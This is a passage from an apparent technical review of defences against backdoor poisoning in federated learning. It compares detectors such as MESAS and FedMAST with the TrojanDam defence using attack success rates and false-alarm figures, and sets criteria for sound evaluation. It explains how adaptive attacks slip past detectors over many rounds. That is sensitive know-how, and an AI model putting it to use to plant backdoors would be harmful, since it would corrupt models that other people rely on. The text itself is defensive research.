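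Using many measures can make a detector unstable, because every added test is another chance of a false alarm. A detector that computes six measures on each of 20 layers and applies four tests to each result runs 480 tests. If each test had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, 38% of rounds without an attack would produce at least one. The server could require stronger evidence before each test raises an alarm, but it would then miss more attacks.

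Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanDam*, tested MESAS with one malicious client among the ten in each round, so honest clients always had a large majority. The backdoor still worked on 60% to 99.7% of triggered inputs across 14 general-purpose attacks. In eight of the 14 tests, MESAS did worse than a simple limit on the length of updates. Attack duration may explain much of the difference from Krauß and Dmitrienko's results. They appear to have measured most of their results after a single poisoned round, while these attacks lasted 100 or 600 rounds, which gave the poisoned updates that MESAS missed time to build up.

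### Evidence from several rounds

FedMAST, a detector published in September 2026, also uses many measures but adds each client's history. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, describe a server that works in four stages:

1. It computes 22 structural features of each update, such as its length, its direction and how much of the change lies in the final layer.
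2. It runs three tests on these features. One compares the client with others in the round, one examines four chosen pairs of features together, and one compares the client with updates accepted in earlier rounds. The server normally rejects a client that fails at least two of them.
3. It runs a separate spectral test, which follows how evenly each client's updates spread their strength across singular values. A client that fails this test is also rejected.
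4. If the round as a whole looks suspicious, it takes the median of the accepted updates for each weight instead of the average, and does not add the round to its history.

The spectral test is meant to catch a small deviation that persists. Each time a client appears, the server multiplies its old score by 0.7 and adds 0.3 times the new measurement. A client that measures 0.8 every time keeps a score of 0.8. One that alternates between 0.8 and −0.8 has a score of 0.30 after five appearances. The threshold is never below 0.5, so the alternating client passes, while the consistent one fails unless many other clients score as high.

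Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST on CIFAR-10. Each round used ten of 100 clients, and one to four of those ten were malicious. Across six attacks, the attack success rate averaged 1.51% over 200 rounds, and ordinary accuracy was 94.84%. They compared FedMAST with one or two other defences per attack, not including MESAS, and those defences left success rates of 85% to 100%.

In the table, attack success is an average over the last 100 rounds. The three right-hand columns show the share of poisoned updates that exceeded each test's threshold, and the bottom row shows the results for an adaptive attack.

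| Attack | Attack success rate | Honest updates rejected | Current-round test | History test | Spectral test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain and Scale (enlarged updates) | 2.6% | 16.3% | 87% | 86% | 65% |
| Neurotoxin (rarely used weights) | 1.1% | 10.4% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| BC-Layers (a few critical layers) | 1.0% | 15.4% | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| LGA (aligned with honest updates) | 1.6% | 23.8% | 2% | 2% | 89% |
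| DBA (trigger split among clients) | 0.9% | 4.2% | 96% | 95% | 35% |
| 3DFed (coordinated clients) | 1.2% | 9.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| CovertLayers (adaptive) | 1.0% | 14.7% | 100% | 100% | 52% |

The current-round and history tests succeed and fail together, as expected of tests that share the same features, and the test on pairs of features follows the same pattern. A vote among three tests like these adds much less than it would if they were independent. If three independent tests each caught 85% of attacks with 5% false alarms, requiring two of the three to agree would catch 94% with 0.7% false alarms. In FedMAST, the spectral test provides the useful second check, since it caught LGA when the others missed it. When Subramanian and colleagues removed it, the share of LGA updates caught fell from 99.7% to 29.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 1.2% to 24.1%.

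FedMAST's main weakness is that it rejected between 4% and 24% of honest updates. Across the six attacks, it rejected 69% of the honest updates trained on five clients' datasets. These made up 6.5% of all honest updates but a third of the wrongful rejections. Unusual class mixes don't seem to be the reason, since the five most frequently rejected clients in the LGA test had about the same mix of classes as everyone else. Ordinary accuracy in that test fell only from 95.7% before the attack to 95.3% at the end, but this average doesn't show how well the model works for people whose data resembles the rejected clients'.

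The main experiments also gave FedMAST a record of 50 rounds without attacks, which a real server may not have. In a test without this record, FedMAST accepted the attacker's updates in the first two rounds and then rejected all 98 later ones. The backdoor reached a success rate of about 20% during those first two rounds.

The adaptive attacker in CovertLayers knew FedMAST's general design and estimated what honest updates look like, but couldn't see the other clients' updates or the server's history and thresholds. FedMAST rejected every poisoned update, but nearly all of them exceeded the thresholds of all three structural tests, so the attack was barely disguised. This result is therefore weak evidence about what a better-informed attacker could do. Subramanian and colleagues leave attackers who target the spectral test, or who return under new identities, to future work.

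MESAS and FedMAST are anomaly-based detectors that each use several measures, so their results don't show how well a signature-based and an anomaly-based detector would work together.

### Responses short of rejection

A defender can delay or inspect a flagged update instead of rejecting it, which makes false alarms less harmful. A hub can block downloads of a flagged adapter while it runs slower tests, though this delays honest uploaders. The owner of a maintained model can keep the old version in service while inspecting the new one. MIST helps with this inspection because it measures the change in each class separately, so the owner can start with examples from the class that changed most.

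If inspection is inconclusive, the owner can return to the trusted version and retrain without the suspicious data. Suppose the new data came in eight batches and the owner suspects that one is poisoned. The owner can retrain on half the batches, test the result to see which half contains the poisoned batch, and repeat the process on that half. Three retraining runs are enough to find the batch if the detector is correct each time.

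A federated server has less time, since the next round can't start without a global model. It can accept a flagged update but limit its size, or take the median of all the updates for each weight. If five clients propose changes of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 20 to a weight, the average is 6.4 and the median is 3.

FedMAST relies heavily on this milder response, using the median in 56% to 100% of the rounds that contained an attacker, depending on the attack. Its low attack success rates therefore aren't due to detection alone. Strict rejection can also produce a low rate, but by excluding honest clients too. *MARS* (2025), which introduces another federated detector, reports that Multi-Krum, FLAME and two other defences limited one attack but excluded too many clients.

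### Defences that need no detection

Detection can fail over a long attack even if it catches most poisoned updates. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, a detector called FreqFed initially caught more than 90% of the poisoned updates in a backdoor attack that split its trigger among several clients. The attack's success rate still reached about 40% by round 600. FreqFed's detection rate then fell below 80%, and the attack's success rate eventually exceeded 90%.

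TrojanDam is an alternative that never tries to identify malicious clients. It builds on the observation that backdoors tend to occupy parts of a network that honest training rarely changes. Small malicious changes to those parts build up because honest clients' updates don't undo them.

TrojanDam tries to make honest training resist such changes by putting the idle parts to use. Before each round, the server does the following:

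1. It takes a set of images unrelated to the task, adds fresh noise to them and gives them random labels. Dai and colleagues call these flood data.
2. It labels a second set of unrelated images with the current model's own predictions, as a substitute for the clients' private data.
3. It finds the image filters most affected by the random labels and trains only those, about 15% of the weights, on both sets together.
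4. It sends the model to the clients, and later shortens any returned update that is longer than average.

Against TrojanDam on CIFAR-10, 12 attacks with fixed or naturally occurring triggers had success rates of 1% to 23% after 600 rounds with one attacker among ten clients. Two attacks that optimised the trigger reached 31% and 36% after only 100 rounds. When the only defence was a limit on the length of updates, the 14 attacks had success rates of 52% to 97%. Attackers who knew which filters TrojanDam would protect and avoided them had success rates of 14% to 20%.

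The protection reduces ordinary accuracy, which was 90.2% in a run without attackers. The next table shows the results under one attack as Dai and colleagues increased the number of flood images.

| Flood images | Round in which the attack success rate reached 35% | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 588 | 89.0% |
| 400 | 1,874 | 87.6% |
| 600 | 1,990 | 87.0% |
| 800 | 2,104 | 86.7% |

Increasing the number of images from 200 to 400 delayed the backdoor by almost 1,300 rounds and lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Adding another 400 lowered accuracy by nearly one more point but delayed the backdoor by only 230 more rounds. In all four cases TrojanDam slowed the backdoor without stopping it. The images also have to be varied. One attack's success rate was 56% to 72% when the flood data was handwritten characters or pure noise, compared with 23% to 29% when it was colour photographs.

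Other defences that skip detection can reduce accuracy more. In one of Krauß and Dmitrienko's tests, a length limit combined with random noise reduced ordinary accuracy from 64% to 52%, and the backdoor worked more often than with plain averaging. A length limit alone has little effect on accuracy and is compatible with secure aggregation, because clients can prove cryptographically that their updates are short enough without revealing them. But Fenaux and colleagues defeated it with only one malicious client.

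These accuracy losses affect users even if nobody attacks, whereas a detector that flags nothing leaves the model unchanged. A defence like TrojanDam therefore makes most sense where attacks are likely, or where a working backdoor would do far more harm than a few extra ordinary errors.

### What a convincing evaluation includes

Defenders can only make this choice sensibly if the published tests resemble their own situation. A convincing evaluation would include at least five things:

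1. The test needs attacks that nobody used during development, including to choose features, layers or thresholds. They should differ in more than the trigger. *SoK*, the review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, tested three detectors that reconstruct triggers. They caught successful attacks that used a visible patch but missed one that left every training label correct.
2. The attacker should know the detector and try to beat its actual measurements. *SoK* describes such tests as rare in its introduction, but its own count is that about 58% of 183 defences consider an adaptive attacker. As CovertLayers shows, an attack can carry that label without being hard to detect. The evaluation should report how many updates both pass the detector and keep a working backdoor, since separate averages can hide the dangerous ones.
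3. The results should include the share of correct alarms at a realistic rate of attack, such as one poisoned update in 1,000. Estimating this requires thousands of clean updates from people who train in different ways.
4. Researchers should repeat each experiment with several random seeds. If a backdoor gets through in one run out of five, three runs have a 51% chance of showing no failure at all. When *SoK* repeated one attack ten times, its success rate varied widely against more than half of the defences. The spread that Subramanian and colleagues report for FedMAST is across the rounds of a run, so it doesn't show this kind of variation.
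5. The detector should also process a long series of clean updates with no attack, because false alarms can increase as the model changes. Dao and colleagues measure false alarms in rounds without malicious clients, and the accuracy of models trained from scratch with each defence switched on and no attack. The accuracy figure can be alarming. With no poisoned data at all, *SoK* found that average accuracy on CIFAR-100 under 13 defences ranged from 4% to 82%.
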